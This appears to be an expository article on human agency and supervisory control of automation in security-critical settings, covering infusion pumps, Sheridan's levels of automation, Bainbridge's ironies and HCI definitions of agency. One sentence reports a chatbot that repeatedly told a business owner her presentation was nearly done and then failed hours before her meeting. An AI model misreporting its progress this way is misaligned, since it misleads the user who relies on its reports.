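# Human agency in automated security-critical systems: how it is defined, measured and designed for

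## People who supervise machines in security-critical work

Human agency is a person's capacity to decide and act so as to influence an outcome. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design those systems around them, define the term in several competing ways. The definition given here fits an arrangement now common in hospitals, security centres and armed forces, in which a machine collects and analyses data, then recommends or takes an action, while a person supervises the machine and answers for the result. That person, commonly called an operator, may be a nurse, a pilot, a soldier or an analyst who looks for intruders on a computer network.

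A security-critical system is one whose failure, error or misuse can injure people or expose them to attack. The term covers both safety, which is protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security, which is protection from attack and deliberate misuse. Engineers often treat the two separately. The difference matters to an operator because an intruder, unlike a worn valve, may deliberately make every display look normal.

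Much of the literature uses the narrower label "safety-critical". Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019), in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, apply it to work in which an incorrect action can have disastrous consequences. Mentler, Reuter and Geisler (2016), in *Introduction to this Special Issue on "Human-Machine Interaction and Cooperation in Safety-Critical Systems"*, distinguish systems that are critical because of their mass or energy, such as aircraft and power plants, from those that are critical because of the information they handle, such as ambulance dispatch centres. They also note that operators' training varies widely. Pilots train at length on the systems they use, crisis managers know their own field but may have little practice with the software, and owners of highly automated cars may have had no training in the automation.

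### One infusion pump, four functions

Infusion pumps, which deliver fluid or medication into a patient's body at a controlled rate, are small and common, but they can kill patients. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of about 56,000 adverse-event reports involving pumps between 2005 and 2009. It also cites recalls of 87 pump models in those years and names poor interface design as one of the main reasons for errors in using medical devices.

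Giving a drug by infusion involves four functions: gathering information (such as the patient's blood pressure or air in the tubing), analysing it, deciding on a dose, and acting by moving the fluid. Before the 1970s the nurse did all four. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how gravity pulled the fluid from a hanging bag while the nurse regulated the drip by hand. Acting was the first function to be automated, by pumps that held a set rate in millilitres per hour. The nurse still worked out the rate and typed it in, but no longer had to keep adjusting the flow.

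Machines next took over part of the information gathering. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* describes sensors that detect air in the line and pressure changes from a blocked vein or an empty bag. The nurse learns of a blockage from an alarm and can spend less time looking at the tubing. The sensors register the state of the pump and its line, but not how the patient is responding to the drug. The alarm also works only if a nurse is close enough to hear it. According to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, current systems do not routinely contact staff at a distance.

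"Smart" pumps automate some of the analysis by comparing the rate the nurse enters with preset limits for that drug and ward, which the hospital stores in a "drug library". *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* distinguishes soft limits, which the nurse can override after confirming, from hard limits, which the nurse cannot override. As *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* explains, a nurse who meets a hard limit must either reprogram the infusion or stop using the safety software. Nurses do run infusions without it, often for mundane reasons. In the neonatal care that *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined, 11–16% of infusions bypassed the software, and staff explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they were using.

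The automated check also covers less than its name suggests. *ECLIPSE* reports that Husch and colleagues studied infusions on standard pumps across a hospital and found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medications. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of the errors. A stand-alone pump has no access to the prescription, so it gives no alert when the wrong drug is infused at a plausible rate. The nurse therefore still does most of the analysis and now also has to judge which alerts to believe.

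Hospitals have been slowest to automate decision-making. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* defines physiological closed-loop control as control in which a measurement from the patient feeds back to the controller. For a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, a clinician sets a target pressure and the controller keeps adjusting the dose to hold it. A 2026 review, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, describes designs ranging from systems that only advise, through systems that wait for a clinician to confirm each step, to controllers that run by themselves and leave the clinician an emergency override. When the controller runs by itself, the nurse no longer chooses doses, but watches and, if the controller fails, takes over control of a blood pressure that the machine has been holding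 steady for hours.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers call this last arrangement supervisory control. A computer with its own sensors and motors runs the process over short periods and within restricted conditions. A person sets the computer's goals, monitors it, and occasionally steps in to reprogram it or work the controls directly. Supervision also includes planning the automatic operation and programming the computer, according to a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES).

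The idea owes much to work under the sea. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying teleoperators, remotely controlled machines that work where divers cannot safely go. The operator of such a machine might guide its arm through every movement needed to take a nut off a bolt. Alternatively, the operator could enter a short program (grip, turn, pull, and turn again if the nut still resists) and then let the computer repeat it. Between those two there are many ways to share the job, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten of them:

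1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
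7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the person.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

At level 5, nothing happens if the operator is busy, confused or asleep, whereas at level 6 the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The operator's influence then depends on having time and noticing. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the operator finds out afterwards. The scale thus combines authority over the action with information about it, which is one reason to be wary of treating it as a measure of a single quantity.

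In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the levels of automation as an answer to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replies that the original report was never meant to provide any.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme. A single number describes a machine badly if the machine does nearly all of one function and almost none of another, so they gave each of the four functions its own level. The smart pump, for example, scores high on acting. It scores high on gathering information about the tubing but at the bottom on gathering information about the patient. Its analysis amounts to comparing a number with a range, and people choose the drug and dose. A closed-loop controller differs mainly in that it measures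 the patient's blood pressure and decides on the dose. The three researchers proposed that designers choose each level chiefly by its effects on the operator's mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Researchers have long run experiments on how much to automate on those grounds.

### Bainbridge's argument

The case for worrying about those effects predates the refinement. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. She ran no experiment, but reasoned from earlier studies and from what operators do in control rooms. She concluded that automation leaves people the hardest cases and removes the practice they need to handle them.

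The argument starts with a designer who thinks of people as unreliable and so automates whatever engineers can specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the situation requires more skill than normal operation.

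Operators also need knowledge to take over, and Bainbridge thought that people acquire useful knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. People don't retain classroom theory without practice. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to build up. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

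She argues that watching a machine is not as easy as it looks. Even a highly motivated person, she writes, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarms break. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they will notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully alert operator would face another problem. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was supposed to improve on.

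The most reliable automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulators where that is impossible. She conceded that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it, and the operator may see no trend until the process is beyond control. Her point is stronger in computer security than in the plants she had in mind, because hiding the fault can be the attacker's whole aim.

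*Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* argues more hopefully that controllers can relieve clinicians of tasks that demand much attention and little thought, freeing them to plan the patient's care. Bainbridge herself cites a study in which pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. The two positions are compatible if automation helps people while it works and causes them problems when it stops. How serious those problems are seems to depend on the process. Bainbridge says a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, and many infusions can probably stop for a few minutes without harm. A vasopressor is more like her example of an aircraft in the air, which somebody or something has to stabilise. She did not think an operator could help with failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, the response to these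 has to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

The argument applies more to some skills than to others. A nurse who programs pumps all day stays practised at programming them. But under closed-loop control, the nurse's ability to adjust a vasopressor by hand when blood pressure falls would fade, and the nurse would need that ability if the controller failed.

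### How operators lose control

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a supervising operator slow to notice and correct a failure. Bainbridge's paper in effect explains this problem, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to reduce it by keeping operators involved.

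Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. A nurse shows this bias by assuming that an infusion bag holds the right drug because no alert appeared. Alarm fatigue means responding less to alerts because so many of them require no action. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* links it to high override rates, with the risk that staff also dismiss an important alert.

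Deskilling is the loss of ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge applied the word to jobs as well as people, because an operator whose work is reduced to monitoring loses both status and skill. She knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

Some of these failures begin with the people who introduce the automation. Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose terms Janssen and colleagues summarise, distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (relying on it too little, for example after false alarms) and abuse (introducing it without considering all the consequences). A hospital that installs a drug library that omits the fluids its nurses use every day comes close to abuse in this sense.

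Through all of this the operator's formal position may not change. When a nurse presses "confirm", the record still shows a human decision. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to medical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, distinguishes supervisory control from autonomy by timing. A device is under supervisory control if the user can intervene when required, and autonomous if the user has no means to intervene in time. Having time is clearly necessary for the person formally in charge to affect what happens, but it is not sufficient. A nurse can have several minutes and no idea what the controller is doing, or can feel in command of a pump that would have delivered the same dose whatever the nurse did.

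## What HCI researchers mean by agency

HCI researchers have used the word "agency" both for a nurse's actual ability to change what a pump delivers and for the mere feeling of being in command of it. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) tried to establish how many meanings the word has. They searched one conference series and five journals for papers with "agency" or "autonomy" in the abstract or keywords. After discarding those that never discussed people's agency, they had 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. The first author read and classified all of them. A second author independently classified only 13, so the counts below depend mostly on one person's reading.

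Only 58 of the papers define either term explicitly, and some of those definitions don't help much, such as one that explains autonomy as "a sense of freedom and autonomy". In another 47, the reader has to infer the meaning from how the word is used, and in 55 more the meaning is unclear or shifts. For example, Gonçalves and colleagues describe a cooperative game in which one player directs and the other acts. They treat agency as making decisions rather than carrying out someone else's orders, but later report that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency in the shooting.

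### Agency, autonomy and control

Of the two main terms, "agency" comes from the Latin *agere*, to set in motion or to do, and "autonomy" from the Greek for "self" and "law". On that basis, agency is about causing things, while autonomy is self-government, or acting on one's own goals and values. People can have one without much of the other. A conscript who launches a missile under orders causes a great deal but may not share the purpose. A patient whose chosen surgeon operates on her causes almost nothing during the operation, but she still governs her own life.

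Researchers do not keep to this division. Peters and colleagues, whom Bennett and colleagues quote, define autonomy as feeling agency and acting in accordance with one's goals and values, so they treat agency as a feeling and as part of autonomy. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways of relating the terms. The first, taken from the philosopher Carina Prunkl, divides autonomy into authenticity (holding beliefs free from manipulation) and agency (being able to act on them, with meaningful options). The second treats agency as one of three conceptions of autonomy, alongside freedom from interference and responsibility (being able to give reasons for one's choices). Pesch suggests that designers might sometimes narrow people's choices and still respect their autonomy, provided people can give good reasons for accepting the system. This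 condition is weaker than it first appears, because people can have excellent reasons for accepting a system even if they cannot affect what it does.

In the same white paper, Simon Parkin describes a case from computer security that shows why the distinction is useful. A browser warns a user away from a site that might be malicious, but suggests no other way to buy the concert tickets she was looking for. Whoever manages security counts this as a success. The user exercised agency in the narrow sense by closing the page herself, but she did not get what she wanted and may never learn whether the danger was real.

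"Control" is harder to separate from agency, and *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) notes that HCI papers often use the two terms interchangeably. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) propose defining agency as intentionally starting an action and experiencing oneself as directing it towards a goal, and control as the means of carrying it out, such as commands, sliders and edits. By this definition, an operator can have plenty of control over a task that another person or a machine started.

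Engineers who build AI agents (software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) use the words differently again. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which a program's "agency" is the range of tools it can use and its "autonomy" is the extent to which it works without supervision. A program with few tools that never consults its user therefore has low agency and high autonomy. Neither is a direct measure of the agency of the person in charge.

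### Four aspects and one radiologist

Bennett and colleagues grouped the meanings they found under four aspects. A paper could count under several aspects, so the numbers add up to more than 161.

| Aspect | Form | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality and identity | Execution | Carrying out a task oneself | 122 |
| | Decision | Choosing what happens | 99 |
| | Self-congruence | An outcome that fits one's goals and values, whoever caused it | 41 |
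| | Self-construction | Effects on one's identity, goals and values | 24 |
| Material and experiential | Material | Actual ability to bring something about | 113 |
| | Experiential | Feeling of agency or autonomy | 79 |
| Time-scale | Micro-interaction | A few seconds or less | 13 |
| | Episode | Up to a few hours | 113 |
| | Life | Days or longer | 77 |
| Independence and interdependence | Independence | Acting without relying on others | 50 |
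| | Interdependence | Acting with others or through their support | 54 |

A radiologist who used to read every chest scan herself might now work with software that reads each scan first, marks suspected abnormalities and drafts a report. The report enters the patient's record once she signs it. This is level 5 in Sheridan and Verplank's list, where the computer acts only if the person approves.

The radiologist no longer searches the image or writes the findings, so she has lost most of the execution, but formally she still makes the decision. It is unclear from the literature whether this leaves her worse off. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues studied a game that also separated directing from acting, and described each role as gaining agency. Other papers in the corpus suggest that people who decide without doing have less agency, and some link the loss of execution to a loss of flexibility when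 people work with intelligent technologies. But the radiologist used to gather the evidence for her decision by searching the image, so if she stops searching, she can only judge whether a draft looks plausible.

She may gain in terms of identity at the same time. If the software finds a small tumour that she would have missed, the outcome is exactly what she wanted, so she gains self-congruence from something she did nothing to cause. It is questionable whether that should count as agency, and it fits autonomy better. Self-construction is slower and harder to judge. After some years of editing drafts, her sense of what is abnormal may come to match whatever the software marks, or she may start to think of herself as a checker rather than a diagnostician.

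The distinction between material and experiential agency matters most for safety. Of the 161 papers, 80 deal only with the material side and 46 only with experience, while 33 discuss both. People's sense of agency can differ from their actual influence. In two of the papers, researchers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. Delaying the stimulation slightly made people feel more agency, although it still acted before they could. The radiologist's software waits for her click, so she may feel fully in charge, but if emergency staff act on the draft before she signs it, her signature doesn't affect those patients' care. She can also feel that she is merely approving the software's work on a day when one of her corrections has stopped an unnecessary operation.

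Over a single shift, the radiologist clears routine scans faster and has more time for difficult ones, but over several years her skill at searching an image fades, as Bainbridge predicted for operators who only monitor. Bennett and colleagues found three papers that describe the opposite exchange, in which people accept a restriction now for the sake of agency later. People with mild cognitive impairment, for instance, accepted blocks or vetoes on risky websites so that they could keep using the web independently. Requiring the radiologist to read some scans without the software would be a similar exchange. Few studies could detect either pattern, since only 41 papers consider both short episodes and longer stretches of life, and most of those treat one only in passing.

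The last aspect concerns other people. The radiologist may no longer need a colleague's second opinion on a doubtful scan, which makes her more independent of her department. But she depends on a company that can change the software overnight, and she may miss the conversations in which she and her colleagues corrected each other. Partala's definition of autonomy in the corpus requires that people determine their own behaviour without external influence. Taken literally, it would count a colleague's good advice as a loss of autonomy. The papers that emphasise interdependence treat other people as part of what makes agency possible, which seems a better starting point for teamwork.

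### What HCI takes from Self-Determination Theory

HCI researchers cite Self-Determination Theory more often than any other theory of autonomy. This theory of human motivation, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people's well-being improves when they satisfy three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). Bennett and colleagues found it in only 17 of the papers they reviewed, mostly on games and user experience.

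In this theory, someone can be autonomous while following a rule, so long as she endorses it. Having options is not the same as autonomy. Deterding, who studied video-game players, explains that choice only makes people more likely to find an activity that suits their values. A radiologist whose hospital requires her to use the software may be autonomous if she believes it helps her patients, while a colleague who disagrees may not be, even though both have the same options when using it.

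If a fit between outcomes and values is enough to make people feel autonomous, designers who apply the theory could increase users' ratings of their autonomy without giving them any more influence. Bennett and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that the experience and the material facts did not diverge in the papers they reviewed that draw on the theory.

HCI researchers have mostly borrowed the part of the theory about basic needs and some standard questionnaires. Bennett and colleagues recommend two parts that HCI has neglected. Organismic Integration Theory describes how people come to adopt outside demands as their own values, and Cognitive Evaluation Theory describes how circumstances such as rewards and pressure strengthen or weaken people's interest in an activity for its own sake. Organismic Integration Theory would help show whether the radiologist has come to agree with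 the software's role or has only stopped objecting. That requires following her for months, and HCI studies rarely last that long. Many papers in the corpus associate agency with well-being or a sense of self, but none compared these outcomes before and after people used a technology, or tracked them over the long term.

### One loose concept or several exact ones

Bennett and colleagues conclude that agency and autonomy are currently "umbrella constructs", broad labels for phenomena that may or may not be related. One remedy would be to drop the labels and study each meaning as a separate, well-defined construct. The argument for this, which they take from earlier work on vague concepts in HCI, is that researchers cannot build up knowledge about something if its meaning changes from study to study.

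The reviewers reject splitting the concept of agency, partly for practical reasons. Emotion and socio-economic status are umbrella concepts too, and researchers still do useful work with them. They think HCI's larger problem is a lack of coordination. Researchers working on digital fabrication, internet-connected devices and accessible technology had all studied how to balance deciding and doing when people delegate to machines or to other people. The reviewers rarely saw work in one area build on findings from another, and splitting the concept might make that worse. It would also make it easier to ignore how the aspects of agency affect each other, for example whether handing over actions that take milliseconds eventually changes how people make decisions in ordinary life.

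They instead want agency and autonomy to become "boundary objects", concepts flexible enough for different research communities to use in their own ways but stable enough that the communities are still discussing the same thing. They acknowledge that this can fail. "Resilience" did not work as a boundary object in sustainability research because different groups' meanings did not overlap in important ways.

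The evidence for their preference is thin. HCI researchers have shared these two words for three decades without much coordination, so sharing a word is not enough to coordinate their work. Their ethical worry is also a reason to split the terms. They describe a study by Bakewell and colleagues of a workplace where staff were given autonomy over scheduling and some decisions, but also took on stress and uncounted work and skipped toilet breaks. Such an employer can truthfully claim to support autonomy in one sense while reducing it in another. In security-critical work the risk is greater. If a supplier promises that its software "keeps the radiologist in control", the hospital needs to know whether the promise concerns her sign-off, her feeling of control or the patient's outcome.

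In practice, the two camps would ask much the same of any single study. Bennett and colleagues want authors to define agency, name the aspects they are studying and claim only outcomes that the study could plausibly affect. An author who does all this has in effect split the concept for that paper. The camps still disagree about whether anyone should then try to connect the pieces. The radiologist's case suggests that someone should, because her gains within a shift may be causing her losses over the years.

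### A literature about other kinds of work

The corpus contains little about hospital staff, security analysts or soldiers. The largest group is 33 papers on ageing and accessibility, followed by 32 on games, social media and entertainment. Another 17 concern work of any kind. Bennett and colleagues list no separate group for safety-critical operation, although a few papers come near it, such as one by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on people making decisions with erroneous algorithmic scores. This is partly because the reviewers did not search human-factors journals, where much of the research on pilots and plant operators appears. That research also tends to use the terms "supervisory control" or "situation awareness" rather than "agency".

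This affects where the definitions are useful. In most of the corpus, the person whose agency is in question also lives with the result. If a player feels powerless, the game is worse for that player. Four of the papers discuss a conflict between agency and safety, but they consider risks that people such as children might pose to themselves. The radiologist's agency matters mainly because of how it affects her patients. If they did better when she had less agency, many people would accept that loss. A literature that treats agency as good for the person who has it offers little guidance on when to accept less of it.

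### Definitions since the review

Researchers continue to propose new definitions. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), for instance, divides agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation, and looks for each in the person, the AI and the two together. Four other proposals would have more definite consequences for the design of the radiologist's software.

Zhang and colleagues, who separate agency from control, reviewed 134 papers on people and AI systems making things together, such as stories, music and code. They classified 106 systems by how much initiative the AI takes: 18 passive, 34 reactive, 12 semi-active, 9 proactive and 33 co-operative. They don't define the categories consistently, first describing a semi-active system as one that starts actions under specific conditions, and later as one that helps when the user asks.

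Their three questions about authority are more useful: who holds it, whether it can shift during the work, and at what level of detail people exercise it. A designer who asked the third question might let the radiologist redraw the outline of a single suspected tumour instead of only accepting or rejecting the whole draft. Zhang and colleagues excluded purely analytical tasks, so their review contains no evidence that this would help her.

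In *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, Hila (2025) makes a more radical criticism, aimed at the comparator model, the dominant explanation of the sense of agency in neuroscience. According to that model, the brain predicts the effects of a movement, compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and attributes the movement to the self when the two match. Enactivism is the view that living beings make sense of the world by acting in it for their own purposes, rather than by passively processing information.

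Hila objects that mismatches do not reliably produce the loss of agency the model predicts. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe cannot detect a mismatch between their movements and what they see, and report no loss of agency. Some patients who have lost bodily sensation report a disturbed sense of agency even though prediction and feedback agree. The model also deals with single movements rather than goals that take years, and it gives no way to distinguish purposeful activity from hours of "doom scrolling", where every swipe has the expected effect.

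Hila would define feelings of agency as emotional engagement in a task combined with sustained, deliberate attention to it. In the paper's example, one person has a chatbot write an essay and makes minor edits, while another asks it for ideas and writes the essay alone. The comparator model does not distinguish between them, but under Hila's definition the second person has more agency.

Signing off AI readings resembles the first case and matches Hila's description of a low-agency task, in which a person gives recognition-based responses in a constrained format. A designer who accepted this account would have the radiologist form her own view before seeing the draft, offer her more complex tools as her skill grew, and prompt her to rest when her errors increased. However, Hila reports no experiment and still defines agency as an experience. By that definition, a radiologist could have agency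 while deeply absorbed in a scan whose result the hospital had already acted on.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) centres on the gap between experience and effect. It is an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, funded by Google and co-written by some of its staff. Beacock, Xu and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and they studied people's perception of having it over months of use rather than over single actions.

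Participants often felt more capable, and errors rarely put them off. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. The authors warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may reflect greater confidence rather than new skill. Most participants were sceptical about AI's effects on society. However, the authors deliberately recruited early adopters who used chatbots every day, so the results may not apply to hospital staff. The study still gives designers a reason not to treat continued use, or reports of feeling empowered, as proof that operators have influence.

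Of the four, only Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, starts from security-critical work. He argues that designers should preserve people's causal control rather than pursue the usual aim of "trustworthy" AI, which he considers a distraction. For Hattab, users have agency if they can form an intention, act on it, and perceive and understand the outcome.

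His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators saw the message "Malfunction 54" with no explanation. They were used to frequent minor faults, so they gave the dose again. They acted intentionally but could not perceive the effect of their action, and more trust in the machine would have made matters worse.

Hattab applies the same reasoning to explanations of AI output. Common explanation methods show which features of a case influenced the model's result, for example that a patient's fever influenced a diagnosis. They do not show whether the fever caused the illness or whether both came from something else. A clinician choosing a treatment needs to know the probability of an outcome Y if somebody intervenes to bring X about, written P(Y|do(X)) in causal inference, rather than P(Y|X), the probability of Y among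 cases where X is observed.

Hattab proposes building what he calls a cockpit instead of a dashboard. The radiologist could override a reading, tell the software to ignore a feature, or rerun it under a different hypothesis, and the display would show how uncertain each result was. He concedes that current causal methods are not yet adequate for the range of clinical situations, and his framework is an untested proposal in a workshop paper. Knowing what causes a disease is also different from having influence over a report, because a radiologist with a perfect causal model might have only thirty seconds to use it.

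The weakest part of the proposal is how Hattab would judge success. Instead of satisfaction or trust, he would measure the performance, safety and efficiency of the person and the AI together. These are sensible things to measure, but none of them is a measure of agency. If the software became accurate enough, a radiologist who signed every draft unread would score very well even though she had no influence on any of the results.

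## Measuring the feeling of control

Hattab would measure the joint performance of person and machine, whereas psychologists have tried to measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event. They either ask people how much control they felt or infer it from small distortions in how people perceive time. To find out whether a person actually caused the event, researchers ask what would have happened if the person had acted differently.

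### Feelings, judgements and ratings

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, using terms from Synofzik and colleagues. The feeling of agency is the low-level experience that comes before any reflection. A nurse who presses "confirm" on an infusion pump, for example, normally has a faint sense of having started it. The judgement of agency is an explicit conclusion about who or what caused an event. If the patient's blood pressure drops an hour later and a colleague asks who changed the dose, the nurse has to work out an answer from what she remembers and what she knows about the pump.

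People can have the feeling and still be unsure of the judgement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of a man in a firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank. He knows that he pulled the trigger, but he may doubt whether he shot the prisoner.

Questionnaires mostly capture judgements. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, describe three kinds. In some, participants answer a yes-or-no question about control. In others, they sort trials into those they controlled, those they partly controlled and those somebody else controlled. Rating scales are the most relevant here. For example, participants may rate from 1 to 7 how much control they felt over an object on a screen.

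Ratings are easy to collect and understand, but people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their experience was the same in all of them. Wen and colleagues point to experiments in which a machine responded after a delay. Ratings of agency fell steadily as the delay grew, although participants still clearly perceived that they were causing the response. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) also describes a self-serving bias, in which people claim good outcomes and distance themselves from bad ones. Operators who are held responsible for an outcome have more reason than most people to do this.

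### How intentional binding works

Because of these problems, many researchers prefer an indirect measure. In 2002 Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported that when people pressed a key to produce a tone, they perceived the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier. When the researchers instead used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the finger move, the interval seemed longer than it was. Intentional binding is the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect, and researchers commonly take a larger shortening to mean a stronger sense of agency.

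The original method uses a clock face with a single hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Participants watch the hand and report where it was when an event occurred. They do this in four blocks of trials, two of which are baselines. The averages in the last column below are invented.

| What happens | What the participant reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| The participant presses a key and no tone follows | Time of the press | 5 ms too early |
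| A tone sounds at a random moment, without a press | Time of the tone | 10 ms too late |
| The participant presses the key and a tone follows after 250 ms | Time of the press | 10 ms too late |
| The participant presses the key and a tone follows after 250 ms | Time of the tone | 35 ms too early |

In this example, the press seems to occur 15 milliseconds later than its baseline, which is the action binding. The tone seems to occur 45 milliseconds earlier than its baseline, which is the effect binding. The total is 60 milliseconds, which is also the difference between the 265-millisecond interval expected from the baselines and the perceived interval of 205 milliseconds.

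If the clock face has sixty divisions, the hand crosses each in about 43 milliseconds, so the effect in the example is less than one and a half divisions. Individual reports vary by much more than that, so Wen and colleagues call the measure very noisy and say it needs many trials per condition. The measure cannot show whether an operator felt in control of one particular decision.

Interval estimation is simpler. Participants estimate the time between an action and its effect, and the researcher subtracts the true length. Suppose a tone follows a key press by 600 milliseconds and people estimate 540 on average, an error of −60. When a machine triggers the first event instead, they estimate 620, an error of +20. The binding effect is the difference between the two errors, 80 milliseconds. Researchers can't tell from this method whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone has shifted,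 but participants don't have to watch a clock, so researchers can use it in more realistic tasks.

Other indirect measures suit operators less well. One relies on the fact that people perceive touches and sounds they produce themselves as weaker than those produced externally. This effect shrinks as the delay between action and sensation grows, but only up to about 200 milliseconds, and many machines respond more slowly than that. Recording brain activity doesn't interrupt the work, but the features that change with the sense of agency also change with other mental processes, so a researcher cannot infer the sense of agency from them alone.

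*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought such methods into HCI. Limerick and colleagues summarise one of its experiments, in which participants caused a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, where a contact microphone picked up the vibration. Binding was significantly greater when they tapped their arm. One explanation Limerick and colleagues suggest is that the tapped arm supplies additional sensations that help people register the action as theirs. Both actions had the same effect on the computer, so a designer could increase binding by changing the input device without giving the user any more influence.

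### Four levels of automation in a flight simulator

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied the measure to supervisory control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA took part, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched a simulated aircraft follow a set flight path until another aircraft, marked with a red circle, appeared in the way. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported success or failure, and the participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

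The researchers varied how much of the work the participant did:

| Condition | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

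Each participant completed the conditions in random order, with nine trials per condition, three at each delay. After each condition, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step towards full automation, participants' interval estimates rose and their ratings of causation fell. The correlation between each participant's four average estimates and four ratings averaged −0.84, so the longer the delay seemed, the less people felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Automation clearly lengthened the estimates when the actual delay was 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, but made no significant difference at 750.

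The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each participant contributes only four points. Any two quantities that change steadily across the same four conditions will correlate strongly, even if they change for unrelated reasons. The result confirms that automation affected both measures, but it does not show that binding reflects the experience people were rating. The ratings are also unsurprising, since participants could see which tasks the machine had taken over.

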